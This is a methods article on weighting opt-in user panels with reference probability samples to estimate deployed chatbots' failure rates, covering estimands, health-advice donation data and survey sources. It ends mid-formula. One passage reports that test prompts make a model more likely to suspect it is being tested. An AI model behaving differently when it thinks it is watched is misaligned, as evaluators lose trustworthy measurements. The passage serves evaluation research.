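# Weighting opt-in user panels with a reference probability sample to evaluate deployed AI systems

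## Opt-in panels, reference samples and pseudo-weights

Some conversations with a public AI chatbot fail because the answer is false, harmful or useless. The direct way to measure the failure rate is to score a random sample of conversations from all users. Cost, privacy and the company's reluctance often prevent this, so evaluators turn to people who have chosen to help, such as paid members of survey panels, visitors to websites that compare models, and users who donate their chat logs or click a feedback button. Can evaluators estimate the failure rate across all users from these volunteers?

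Survey statisticians faced the same problem when opinion research moved to the web. To correct for it, they compare the volunteers with a second sample, drawn at random from the population of interest, and use the comparison to estimate how likely each kind of person was to volunteer. They then give more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to volunteer. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions it needs to give the right answer.

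### An invented chatbot

An invented chatbot has one million users, of whom 70% are light users and 30% are heavy users. For each user, one randomly drawn conversation counts as a failure or not. The failure rate is 10% among light users and 25% among heavy users, perhaps because heavy users bring harder tasks. An evaluator who knows none of this has a panel of 2,000 volunteers. Light and heavy volunteers have the same failure rates as other light and heavy users.

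| Invented example | Light users | Heavy users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True failure rate | 10% | 25% | 14.5% |
| Panel members | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Failures in the panel | 60 | 350 | 410 |

The million users are a finite population, a countable set of units, each with a fixed value, whose average or total the evaluator wants to know. They are also the target population, the full set about which the evaluator wants to make a statement. A probability sample is one in which every unit of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Statisticians call that chance the inclusion probability and write it $\pi_i$ for unit $i$. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls its inverse, $d_i = 1/\pi_i$, the basic design weight. A user who had one chance in a thousand of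 selection gets a weight of 1,000 and represents about a thousand users.

Users need not all have the same chance of selection, as long as the chances are known. Suppose the company drew one heavy user in every 100 and one light user in every 1,000. Its sample would hold 3,000 heavy users with 750 failures and 700 light users with 70 failures, a raw failure rate of 22%. Weighting each heavy user by 100 and each light user by 1,000 gives an estimated 75,000 failures among heavy users and 70,000 among light users, or 14.5% of the million users.

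Members of an opt-in panel choose to take part, and their chances of inclusion are unknown. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, describe the usual web version, in which people sign up on particular websites and then answer many surveys, often for a reward. In one recruitment drive that they cite, just over 6% of the people who clicked through from a banner advertisement finished joining. Those who do join are also unrepresentative. A 2006 study of Dutch online panels found too many voters and heavy internet users and too few churchgoers.

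The invented panel leans the same way, and its raw failure rate is 410 out of 2,000, or 20.5%, which is six points too high. A panel of 200,000 volunteers in the same proportions would still give 20.5%, only with more apparent precision. The American magazine *Literary Digest* had the same problem in 1936, when it collected 2.3 million mail surveys, mostly from better-off people, and forecast a landslide for Alf Landon in an election where Franklin Roosevelt carried all but two states.

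The evaluator doesn't know the make-up of the population but can estimate it from a reference sample, which is a probability sample of the target population that records the same background variables as the panel. Lee (2006), in *Propensity Score Adjustment as a Weighting Scheme for Volunteer Panel Web Surveys*, points out that the reference sample need not record the outcome. For the chatbot, the evaluator could ask 1,000 randomly drawn users how much they use it, without reading their conversations. About 700 of them will be light users and 300 heavy, give or take 15.

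If the split is exactly 700 light users and 300 heavy users, the evaluator can estimate each group's probability of joining the panel. Some 600 of 700,000 light users joined, or 1 in 1,167, and 1,400 of 300,000 heavy users, or 1 in 214. The inverses of these estimated participation probabilities, 1,167 and 214, are pseudo-weights, which the evaluator uses as if they were design weights. The 60 failures among light users then represent 70,000 and the 350 among heavy users represent 75,000, which gives an estimate of 14.5%, the true rate. An outsider who doesn't know how many users the chatbot has would get the same result, because only the ratio between the weights matters for a rate.

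With one variable and two groups, this weighting simply restores the 70/30 mix, an older technique called post-stratification. Real volunteers differ from the population in many ways at once, so the evaluator needs a regression model to estimate the participation probabilities.

### Weighting the people or predicting the outcome

In this approach, which Elliott and Valliant call quasi-randomisation, the analyst treats self-selection as a random draw with unknown probabilities. The participation probability is a modelling device, since no actual random draw decides who joins a panel. It also combines several events, because a chatbot user has to see the invitation, accept it, receive a task and finish it, and different kinds of people may drop out at each stage.

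An alternative approach models the outcome instead of participation. The evaluator learns from the panel that the chatbot fails 10% of light users and 25% of heavy users, then applies those rates to the 700,000 light users and 300,000 heavy users in the population. The answer here is again 14.5%, because both approaches use the same four numbers. With many background variables, they give different answers. One set of pseudo-weights can be used for any outcome, such as failures, refusals or satisfaction. An outcome model may be specific to one of these and can be more precise for it, but it gives wrong estimates if the analyst leaves out an important variable. Elliott and Valliant left open which approach is more useful.

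*Nonprobability Samples* (Valliant, 2017) reports a small trial that gives a rough idea of how much adjustment helps. Valliant built a population of 20,000 from the records of an American health survey and drew 200 "volunteers" from the roughly 60% who had internet access at home, with the young more likely to join. People aged 65 and over made up 21.7% of the population but only 4.5% of the volunteers. Among the volunteers, 28.5% reported excellent health, against 17.9% in the population. Pseudo-weights brought the estimate down to 21.6% and an outcome model to 21.2%, so each removed about two thirds of the error. On smoking, the unadjusted estimate was 48.0% and the true figure 53.0%, and both methods overshot, with estimates of 56.1% and 54.8%. The standard errors were four to five points, so a single draw of 200 is not enough to tell which method is more accurate or how much of the remaining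 error is bias.

An analyst can also combine a participation model with an outcome model. Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, treat these doubly robust estimators as a third family of methods. The analyst predicts the outcome for everyone in the reference sample, uses the weighted panel to estimate the average prediction error, and corrects for it. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, a response to a review by the statistician Changbao Wu, explains why only one of the two models has to be right. The correction cancels the error in the predictions if the participation model is right, and if the outcome model is right, the prediction errors average out to zero even with poor weights.

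### From census districts to web panels

Statisticians argued for decades about whether a sample has to be random. Anders Kiær, the director of Norway's statistics bureau, presented hand-picked "representative" samples in 1895, and the debate settled only when Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, made the case for random selection. His main example was a sample chosen by Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, who had to decide which records of Italy's 1921 census to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts to resemble the whole, but the match was poor for many census variables. Random sampling was then the standard until response rates fell (in the Pew Research Center's typical telephone surveys, from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012) and web panels offered quick, cheap answers. Around 2000, according to Lee, the polling firm Harris Interactive proposed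 adjusting its web volunteers with a parallel reference survey. Elliott and Davis (2005), in *Obtaining cancer risk factor prevalence estimates in small areas*, used estimated participation probabilities to combine two official American health surveys, neither of them an opt-in panel, and Elliott later extended the algebra to volunteers. Sources disagree about what a 2007 paper by Douglas Rivers contributed. Elliott and Valliant cite it for matching each volunteer to a member of a probability sample and borrowing that person's weight, while *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* credits it with apparently the first use of logistic regression to weight volunteers with a reference sample, which seems to conflict with Lee's account of Harris Interactive. Valliant and Dever (2011), in *Estimating Propensity Adjustments for Volunteer Web Surveys*, set out the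 assumptions under which the weights are valid and showed that ignoring the reference sample's design weights biases the estimates even when the participation model is correct. The 2017 review by Elliott and Valliant presented quasi-randomisation and outcome modelling side by side.

### What has to be true

Common support, one of four assumptions that Beresovsky and colleagues list, means that every kind of person in the population had some chance of joining the panel. If the invented company never shows its invitation to business customers, the panel contains none of them, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. Valliant thinks that many applications probably violate the assumption, since some people would never volunteer for anything. Their absence does little harm if they resemble the joiners on everything relevant, because the joiners can stand in for them. It does more harm if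 a whole class of users has no one on the panel.

Ignorable participation is the assumption that, among people alike on the shared variables (those measured the same way in the panel and the reference sample), taking part is unrelated to the outcome. The invented panel was built to satisfy this assumption. Suppose instead that light users join more readily after a bad experience, so that the chatbot has failed 15% of the light users on the panel but still only 10% of light users in general. The weighted estimate becomes 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 25% = 18%, and the error can't be detected from the two samples. Valliant and Dever found that modelling participation does not correct the bias in such a case. Elliott and Valliant add that in most applications no one can verify the assumption, because the outcomes of people who did not take part are unknown. Partial tests exist, but they need extra information.

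One of the two remaining conditions, which are discussed less often, is that people should take part independently of one another, given the shared variables. An office manager who signs up a team of forty violates this condition. The estimate may still be about right on average, but forty colleagues with similar tasks provide less information than forty strangers, so a margin of error calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

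The two samples should also be independent: among similar users, selection for the reference sample should not change the odds of being on the panel. A company violates this condition if it ends its reference survey with an invitation to join the panel. Accidental overlap is harmless, and in the invented example we would expect about two people to be in both samples. Beresovsky and colleagues describe a method that allows for any amount of overlap.

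### Volunteers in AI evaluation

AI evaluators draw on four main kinds of opt-in pool, which differ in how much the evaluator can find out about the volunteers. Recruited panels are the closest to ordinary survey research. A firm such as Prolific supplies people who do tasks for pay, and the evaluator can ask them about anything that seems useful as a shared variable. But they may not use the product in question, and they are doing assigned tasks.

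Open voting sites such as Chatbot Arena let any visitor compare answers from different models and pick the better one, so the voters are self-selected. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe the users behind Chatbot Arena and two large conversation collections, LMSYS-1M and WildChat, as narrow communities who mostly make coding and task-oriented requests. If a site doesn't ask visitors about themselves, the evaluator has very little information to use for weighting.

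An advantage of donated chat histories is that people wrote them for their own purposes. Donors decide whether to share and can also decide what to leave out, so selection affects which conversations are included as well as which people. Some projects collect background details. For example, Kirk and colleagues mention OpenConvos, which lets contributors add demographic information.

Ignorable participation is probably least plausible for in-product feedback, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Users often click because the answer was very good or very bad, so participation depends directly on the outcome. But the company can see how all users behave, whether or not they click, which gives it shared variables that no outsider can match.

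PRISM is an unusually well-documented recruited panel. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to enroll 1,500 English-speaking people, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each participant first completed a survey on demographics, values and use of AI, and 1,396 of them then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to the participant, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

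PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile, so an analyst can reweight the data in ways that an anonymous voting site does not allow. The profiles include a measure similar to the light/heavy split in the invented example: 7% of participants said they used language models every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. The British and American samples match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. They are still not probability samples, because their members chose to join Prolific and take this task. The census also describes residents, not chatbot users. Elsewhere, PRISM used quotas to give each world region a similar presence, so the pooled sample does not represent any actual population. PRISM reports that its sample leans White, Western and educated.

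The results varied with who took part. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Part of this variation is noise, since Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random draws of 100 participants were unstable. OpenAI's GPT models did markedly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena data that the researchers analysed by the same method. The researchers give differences in topics, people and incentives as possible reasons. Weighting on background variables could at best remove the part of this gap that comes from differences in people.

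## Defining the quantity to be estimated

The 14.5% figure for the invented chatbot depends on choices that the first calculation did not explain. Each user counts once, however much they use the chatbot, and the chatbot is assumed to have stayed the same while the evaluator collected conversations. The estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate. For a deployed AI system, it specifies a unit (a user, a conversation or a single reply), a population, a version of the system and a period. Two evaluators who choose different estimands can get different but correct failure rates from the same data.

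Benchmarks raise a simpler form of the problem. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. Neither figure is a failure rate among users, who may ask about quite different things. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) likewise distinguishes a benchmark score from a "deployment estimand".

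### What the outcome depends on

In an ordinary survey, each person has one value for each question. A person either voted or didn't, and the researcher can write the answer as $y_u$ for person $u$. The outcome of a chatbot conversation needs more:

$$y = f(u, x, h, v)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $x$ is the prompt, $h$ is the history (earlier messages and anything the product has stored from past conversations) and $v$ is the version of the system. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently across runs, $f$ is best read as a probability of failure.

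In a survey, the researcher asks everyone the same question, so only the person varies and $x$, $h$ and $v$ are unnecessary. Chatbot users write their own prompts ($x$) and build up their own histories ($h$), and the company can change the version ($v$) at any time. The formula still needs to include the user, partly because different people ask different things, and partly because the same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

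### Averages over users and over conversations

Suppose user $u$ has $M_u$ conversations in a month and a share $p_u$ of them fail. With $N$ users, the two obvious averages are

$$\theta_{\text{users}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u p_u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{\text{conversations}} = \frac{\sum_u M_u p_u}{\sum_u M_u}.$$

Suppose light users of the invented chatbot have 10 conversations a month and heavy users have 100, with the same failure rates as before. The 700,000 light users then have 7 million conversations, of which 700,000 fail, and the 300,000 heavy users have 30 million, of which 7.5 million fail. That makes 8.2 million failures in 37 million conversations, or 22.2%, while the average over users is still 14.5%. The gap equals the covariance between $M_u$ and $p_u$ divided by the mean of $M_u$, so it is zero only if usage and failure rate are uncorrelated across users.

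The average over conversations suits an evaluator who wants to know how much bad advice the chatbot gives. It's a poor guide to how the chatbot treats most people, because heavy users are 30% of users but account for 81% of conversations. Real usage is at least as uneven. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected full chat histories from 1,252 people and found a mean of 162 conversations per person but a median of 60.

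A third quantity is the share of users who had at least one failure. If failures are independent, this share is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, for light users and nearly 100% for heavy users, which gives 76% overall. The share also rises with the length of the period. Over a year, nearly every user of the invented chatbot would have had a failure, even if the chatbot got no worse.

Companies publish both the share of users and the share of messages that show a given behavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week and 0.01% of messages. The company's figures for suicidal intent (0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages) are harder to compare because the message figure includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

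### ChatGPT's health advice in four countries

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, October 2026) reported rates of both kinds for the same set of real conversations. The researchers recruited active ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant exported their entire ChatGPT history, ran a script that removed names and email addresses, and uploaded the rest for a payment in line with the local minimum wage. The 1,252 donors supplied 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers sorted these by topic and found 15,555 about health, from 754 of the donors.

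Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then judged ChatGPT's replies. It rated each reply on the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, and combined these ratings into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). A conversation got the score of its worst reply, so long conversations had more chances to score badly. The researchers counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. As a check, one of them read 100 conversations from each country and found a concrete fault in all 128 that the judge had marked as high-risk. This supports the high-risk labels but doesn't show how many dangerous replies the judge missed.

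| Country | Health conversations | High-risk conversations | Donors with a health conversation | Of these, donors with at least one high-risk conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 324 | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 159 | 51.6% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 164 | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 107 | 61.7% |

One could report from these data that ChatGPT's health advice is risky in a fifth of conversations, or that it is risky for most users. These can both be true because many users have several health conversations. The median Indian donor in the table had four, and if each had a 21.5% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 62%. The user rates leave out the 498 donors who never asked about health. About 433 donors had a high-risk conversation, which is 57% of those who asked about health but 35% of the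 whole panel.

Depending on the country, 39.8% to 47.7% of conversations about managing a specific condition were high-risk, compared with 7.9% to 11.9% of requests for general health information. A panel that attracted more people with chronic illnesses would therefore show a higher rate of high-risk conversations for the same chatbot.

The judge first scored replies using only the current conversation. For 5,657 conversations, from 427 donors, earlier chats had revealed something lasting about the person's health or circumstances, which a second model compiled into a profile. When the judge scored the same replies again with the profile, the high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13.4 to 16.6 percentage points depending on the country. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy strength exercises to a user in India who had had surgery on the small intestine. The advice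 looked safe without that history, and the judge's score fell from 6 to 1 when the history was included.

This increase doesn't apply to all 15,555 conversations, because those with a profile were riskier to begin with. Some of the increase may also come from the new instructions, which told the judge to go through the user's vulnerabilities and allowed it to deduct a point for very vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards, which used the same scales both times, also moved towards greater risk. That is good evidence for the direction of the change, but weaker evidence for its exact size.

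The figures describe Clickworker members in four countries who actively used ChatGPT and were willing to share their history for money. The researchers set no quotas for age, gender, education or place of residence, and they warn against reading the results as national rates. The figures exclude people who use AI only through WhatsApp, a search engine or a rival such as Gemini.

### Selecting people, then conversations

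A conversation reaches the evaluator in two stages. Its user has to join the panel, and the conversation then has to enter the data. If $\pi_u$ is the user's probability of joining and $\pi_{j|u}$ is the probability that the evaluator gets conversation $j$ once the user has joined, the conversation's overall probability of inclusion is

$$\pi_{uj} = \pi_u \times \pi_{j|u}.$$

On the invented panel, 1 light user in 1,167 joined, and the evaluator drew one of that person's 10 conversations at random. To estimate the average over conversations, the evaluator gives each scored conversation from a light user a weight of 1,167 times 10, or about 11,670. For a heavy user, the weight is 214 times 100, or about 21,430. With these weights, the panel's 60 failures among light users count as 700,000 and its 350 among heavy users count as 7.5 million, and the estimate is 22.2%. If the evaluator uses only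 the weights for joining, 1,167 and 214, the result is the average over users. An evaluator who wants the average over conversations has to know how many conversations each member had.

The Clickworker donors uploaded complete histories, so $\pi_{j|u}$ was close to 1 unless they had deleted something beforehand. Other collections depend on what people decide to share. Suppose members of the invented panel choose which conversation to submit, and are twice as likely to submit a failed conversation as a successful one. Failures then make up 18.2% of what light users submit and 40% of what heavy users submit. Even if the weights correct perfectly for who joined, the estimated average over users is 24.7% instead of 14.5%. The evaluator can prevent this bias by drawing the conversations at random, but can't correct it by learning more about the members.

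### Prompts written for a test

In many panels, the evaluator asks members to create new conversations rather than collecting existing ones. The subjects are sometimes set, as when PRISM asked for two conversations on a controversial topic. Such conversations have no probability of selection from normal use, because they would not have taken place without the study.

Suppose the invented panel is given difficult test prompts, and the chatbot fails on 30% of them for light users and 40% for heavy users. With the correct 70/30 mix of light and heavy users, the weighted failure rate is 33%. No weights could bring it down to 14.5%, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest rate in it. Weighting people changes how much each group counts, but each group's failure rate still comes from the test prompts.

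Evaluators often choose difficult prompts because ordinary traffic contains too few serious failures to study. OpenAI chose the mental-health conversations in its tests because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Prompts written by experts can also be too tidy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends mixing in real users' questions with their messy phrasing intact, because a test of only polished expert questions will miss important kinds of failure.

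The wording of a question can affect a model's accuracy even when the content stays the same. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented characters, then checked that each version still contained the information needed for the answer. One model, Qwen-3-32b, answered 78% of common-sense questions correctly in the styles on which models did best and 73% in those on which they did worst. On programming tasks, its accuracy fell from 18% to 12%. Of the 14 characters whose style most consistently led to poor results, nine had not finished high school. The styles are a language model's imitations, and Truong and colleagues stress that they don't show how any real group writes.

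*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that test prompts are a poor guide to normal use. The researchers, from OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply, to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after its release. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for prompts that the company had selected because they had caused trouble before. The real conversations were also much less likely to make the model suspect a test. But the predicted rates could be far off. For one kind of misbehaviour, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of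 their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, and not to changes in what users asked.

In principle, an evaluator could weight prompts as well as people. This would require a random sample of real conversations to estimate what users ask about. The weighting would not help with kinds of request that the test left out.

### The user's history

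A model can answer a real user's exact prompt differently in a test that lacks the user's history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific and asked them to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API that kept no memory of any user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a user's history, but only 35% of the time in users' own accounts. On one medical benchmark question, each of the four possible answers appeared in at least one user's account.

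It is hard to attribute the whole difference to memory, because a consumer app may also give the model instructions or tools that the API lacks. Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation without the apps to see how much personalisation could change benchmark scores, putting chat histories from WildChat before 514 benchmark questions. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. Some of these new answers would probably have appeared by chance in another ten runs without a history. The model's overall score also varied across simulated users, by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

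A user's name, writing style or stated identity can have a similar effect, according to Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026). They varied Chilean names across nine kinds of request and found systematic differences in three models' answers, most consistently on employment. Products that remember such details can carry them into later conversations. Conversation length also matters. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes become less reliable over many messages.

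Panel members who use their own accounts bring these influences with them, which is an advantage over automated tests. Giving everyone a fresh account removes these influences, and weighting can't restore them. Such a panel can instead estimate how the chatbot treats new users with a given mix of backgrounds, which is a different estimand.

### Versions and periods

Suppose an update in the middle of the month halves every failure rate of the invented chatbot. The average over users for the month would be about 10.9%, a rate that neither version had.

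The health-advice study covers more than three years of such changes. The high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. In India it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%, then fell to 13.8% with GPT-5.2. The 21.5% for India is thus an average over several versions, with weights that depend on when the donors asked about their health. Differences between users don't fully explain the rise. Among the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health, the high-risk share of conversations was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. But their questions may have changed in the meantime, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

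A model's name doesn't identify which version the evaluator measured. On one of its difficult mental-health tests, OpenAI found that 27% of replies from an earlier GPT-5 met its standards, compared with 92% from an updated GPT-5. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems sold to businesses, uses eight components to identify a system. Results can also depend on the period measured, even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model arrived, although some of the weekly variation may reflect changes to the company's standing instructions to its models.

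If users can choose between models, a model's failure rate also depends on who chooses it. A model that attracts people with hard problems will look worse than an equally good one that attracts people with easy problems. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) therefore defines a model's value as the average outcome if the full target population used it, written $\mathbb{E}[Y(\operatorname{do}(A=a))]$, where "do" means that everyone gets model $a$, whatever they would have chosen. This is the right estimand for deciding which model to offer everyone, but measuring how much trouble a model now causes requires the failure rate among its current users.

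### The wrong population

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) shows what can happen when an analyst weights to the wrong population. In June 2026, Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults on Prolific who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The sample was meant to represent adults who use AI, but no census counts them. Zou therefore combined census data on age and education with published estimates of how many people in each group use AI, and weighted the sample to match the resulting mix.

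Zou compared these weights with several alternatives on four results, which were the shares of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the share worried about how companies use their data. Leaving out the weights moved the results by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Adding industry to the weights moved them by 0.7 points, and adding rough estimates for income and employment by 1.6. Weighting to the general adult population moved them by 3.6 points. ChatGPT's share fell from 58% to 52% and Gemini's rose from 25% to 31%, because the general-population weights gave more influence to groups that are less likely to use AI at all.

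Some of that movement may be noise, because the general-population weights were so uneven that the 1,999 answers gave only about as much precision as a simple random sample of 620, compared with about 1,800 under Zou's preferred weights. The close agreement between the other schemes doesn't prove that they are correct, because they all reweight the same Prolific members. Zou's weights count each AI user once, so they would give an average over users rather than conversations.

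## Choosing the reference sample and the shared variables

Weighting gives the panel the same mix of people as the reference sample, so errors in that sample carry over into the estimate. For the invented chatbot, the weighted failure rate is 10% plus 15 points times the share of heavy users in the reference sample. The true share of 30% gives 14.5%. If half of the reference sample were heavy users, the result would be 17.5%, no matter how large the panel was.

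### Requirements for a reference sample

The reference sample has to be a probability sample of the estimand's population, from the same period. It also has to be large enough, and its questions have to match the panel's. The table shows the same panel with one requirement violated at a time.

| What goes wrong (all invented) | Heavy users in the reference sample | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
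| Nothing | 30% | 14.5% |
| The survey covers users of every chatbot, who are lighter users on average | 20% | 13.0% |
| The company draws heavy users ten times as often as light ones, and the evaluator ignores the design weights | 81% | 22.2% |
| The sample leaves out business accounts, which belong to 100,000 heavy users | 22% | 13.3% |
| The survey counts weekly users as heavy, while the panel counts only daily users | 40% | 16.0% |
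| The survey dates from a time when few people used the chatbot heavily | 10% | 11.5% |
| The survey has 100 users instead of 1,000 | 21% to 39% in most samples | 13.2% to 15.8% |

In every row the weighted panel matches its reference sample exactly, so the evaluator can't detect the error by comparing the two. Using the design weights would correct the 22.2%, and a larger sample would narrow the range in the last row. Errors from population, coverage, wording and period would remain at any sample size.

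People may answer inaccurately even when both surveys ask identical questions. Suppose that a fifth of heavy users, in both the panel and the reference sample, describe themselves as light users. Of the 880 panel members who now appear to be light users, 280 are really heavy users, and the chatbot fails 14.8% of the group. The weighted estimate is 17.2%, so weighting removes only a little over half of the panel's six-point error. Wrong answers do occur. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 1,043 British people who had said in a screening survey that they used conversational AI at least weekly. In the main survey, 43 of them said that they didn't use it.

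### Surveys about AI use

A recent Pew Research Center survey is close to a ready-made reference sample for American chatbot users. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, all from a panel that Pew now recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. In the survey, 49% said they used AI chatbots. The sample includes 2,605 of these users, and estimates for them have a margin of error of 2.2 points.

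Pew gave these users five options for how often they used a chatbot. Of these users, 8% chose "almost constantly", 25% "several times a day", 16% roughly daily, 20% several times a week and 31% "less often". Pew asked nine yes/no questions about what they used chatbots for, and 86% searched for information, 42% sought medical advice, 20% wanted emotional support and 8% wanted companionship. Among users with jobs, 63% used chatbots for work. Pew also asked all adults whether they used ChatGPT, and 44% did. It asked only half of the respondents about each of six other products, of which Gemini (24%) and Copilot (17%) were the most common.

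These answers fit an evaluation of chatbots in general better than an evaluation of one product. Someone who uses Gemini every day and ChatGPT once a month counts as a daily chatbot user. The sample also includes few users of smaller products. Of the 2,555 people Pew asked about Claude, 6%, or about 150, said they used it, and the same half of the sample contains fewer than 80 users of Character.ai. The published questions don't cover paid plans or how long people have used chatbots.

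Pew chose its addresses at random, but most of the people it approached didn't end up in the survey. About 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the members sampled for this survey replied. Multiplied together, these rates give a response rate of 3%. Pew compensates by adjusting its weights to population figures on age, education, party, religion, frequency of internet use and other traits. None of these figures concerns AI, so the survey could still contain too many or too few heavy chatbot users. The survey therefore also relies on a form of ignorable participation. But AI enthusiasts couldn't sign themselves up, so they are less likely to be heavily overrepresented than on an open website.

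A survey like this also goes out of date quickly. The share of American adults who reported using ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% a year later. Between the two surveys, Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. People who tried it once and gave up should be less likely to answer yes to the new wording, so the growth is probably real.

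### The provider's own logs

A company can count each user's conversations from its logs instead of relying on users' recall. The logs also cover people who would never answer a survey. But the samples companies have publicly described leave out some of their users.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard classified a random selection of messages from May 2024 to June 2025. The messages came only from the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), although the paper describes the underlying conversations as a representative sample. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the exclusions included business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who were not logged in.

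OpenAI now publishes this work regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. The company excludes enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex, and warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. *Download data and methodology*, which OpenAI wrote for an earlier release, lists further exclusions: users who had opted out of model training or gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts.

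Several of these exclusions could be related to failures. People may delete embarrassing conversations, and those who handle confidential material may opt out of training. For an evaluation of how well a chatbot resists misuse, the most damaging exclusion would be banned accounts. An outsider can't calculate the error without knowing how large these groups are.

The sampling unit also matters. For Signals, OpenAI gives every message the same chance of selection, so heavy users make up a larger share of the sample than of the user base. An evaluator who mistook heavy users' share of the sample for their share of users would overstate the invented chatbot's average over users.

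Outsiders also get only summary statistics, to which OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy. They can adjust a panel to match a published figure, such as the share of messages about a topic, but can't fit a model that compares individual panel members with individual users. Some background variables would not match even with individual data, because OpenAI infers gender from first names and location from internet addresses, whereas a panel would normally ask its members. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that guessing gender from names is especially unreliable for Indian names.

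The company faces none of these limits on access, and could even score a random sample of conversations directly instead of using the panel.

### Census figures

A census measures age, sex and education well for nearly everyone, but it doesn't record who uses a chatbot, so it describes the wrong population for weighting a panel of users. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. Weighting a panel of ChatGPT users to the age mix of all adults would therefore give the oldest group about three times too much influence relative to the youngest. In the British screening survey, men and people in the middle age range were more likely than others to be regular users, so census weights would misrepresent the sex mix of users as well as their ages.

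Census figures are still useful for building a profile of AI users like Zou's. Weighting to such a profile can correct the panel's age and education mix, but not its share of heavy users.

### Which variables help

Pew researchers who compared ways of weighting opt-in surveys found that the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of statistical method. A variable reduces bias only if it predicts both taking part and the outcome. If it divides users into two groups, the error that weighting on it removes is

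$$(s_{\text{panel}} - s_{\text{population}}) \times (r_1 - r_0),$$

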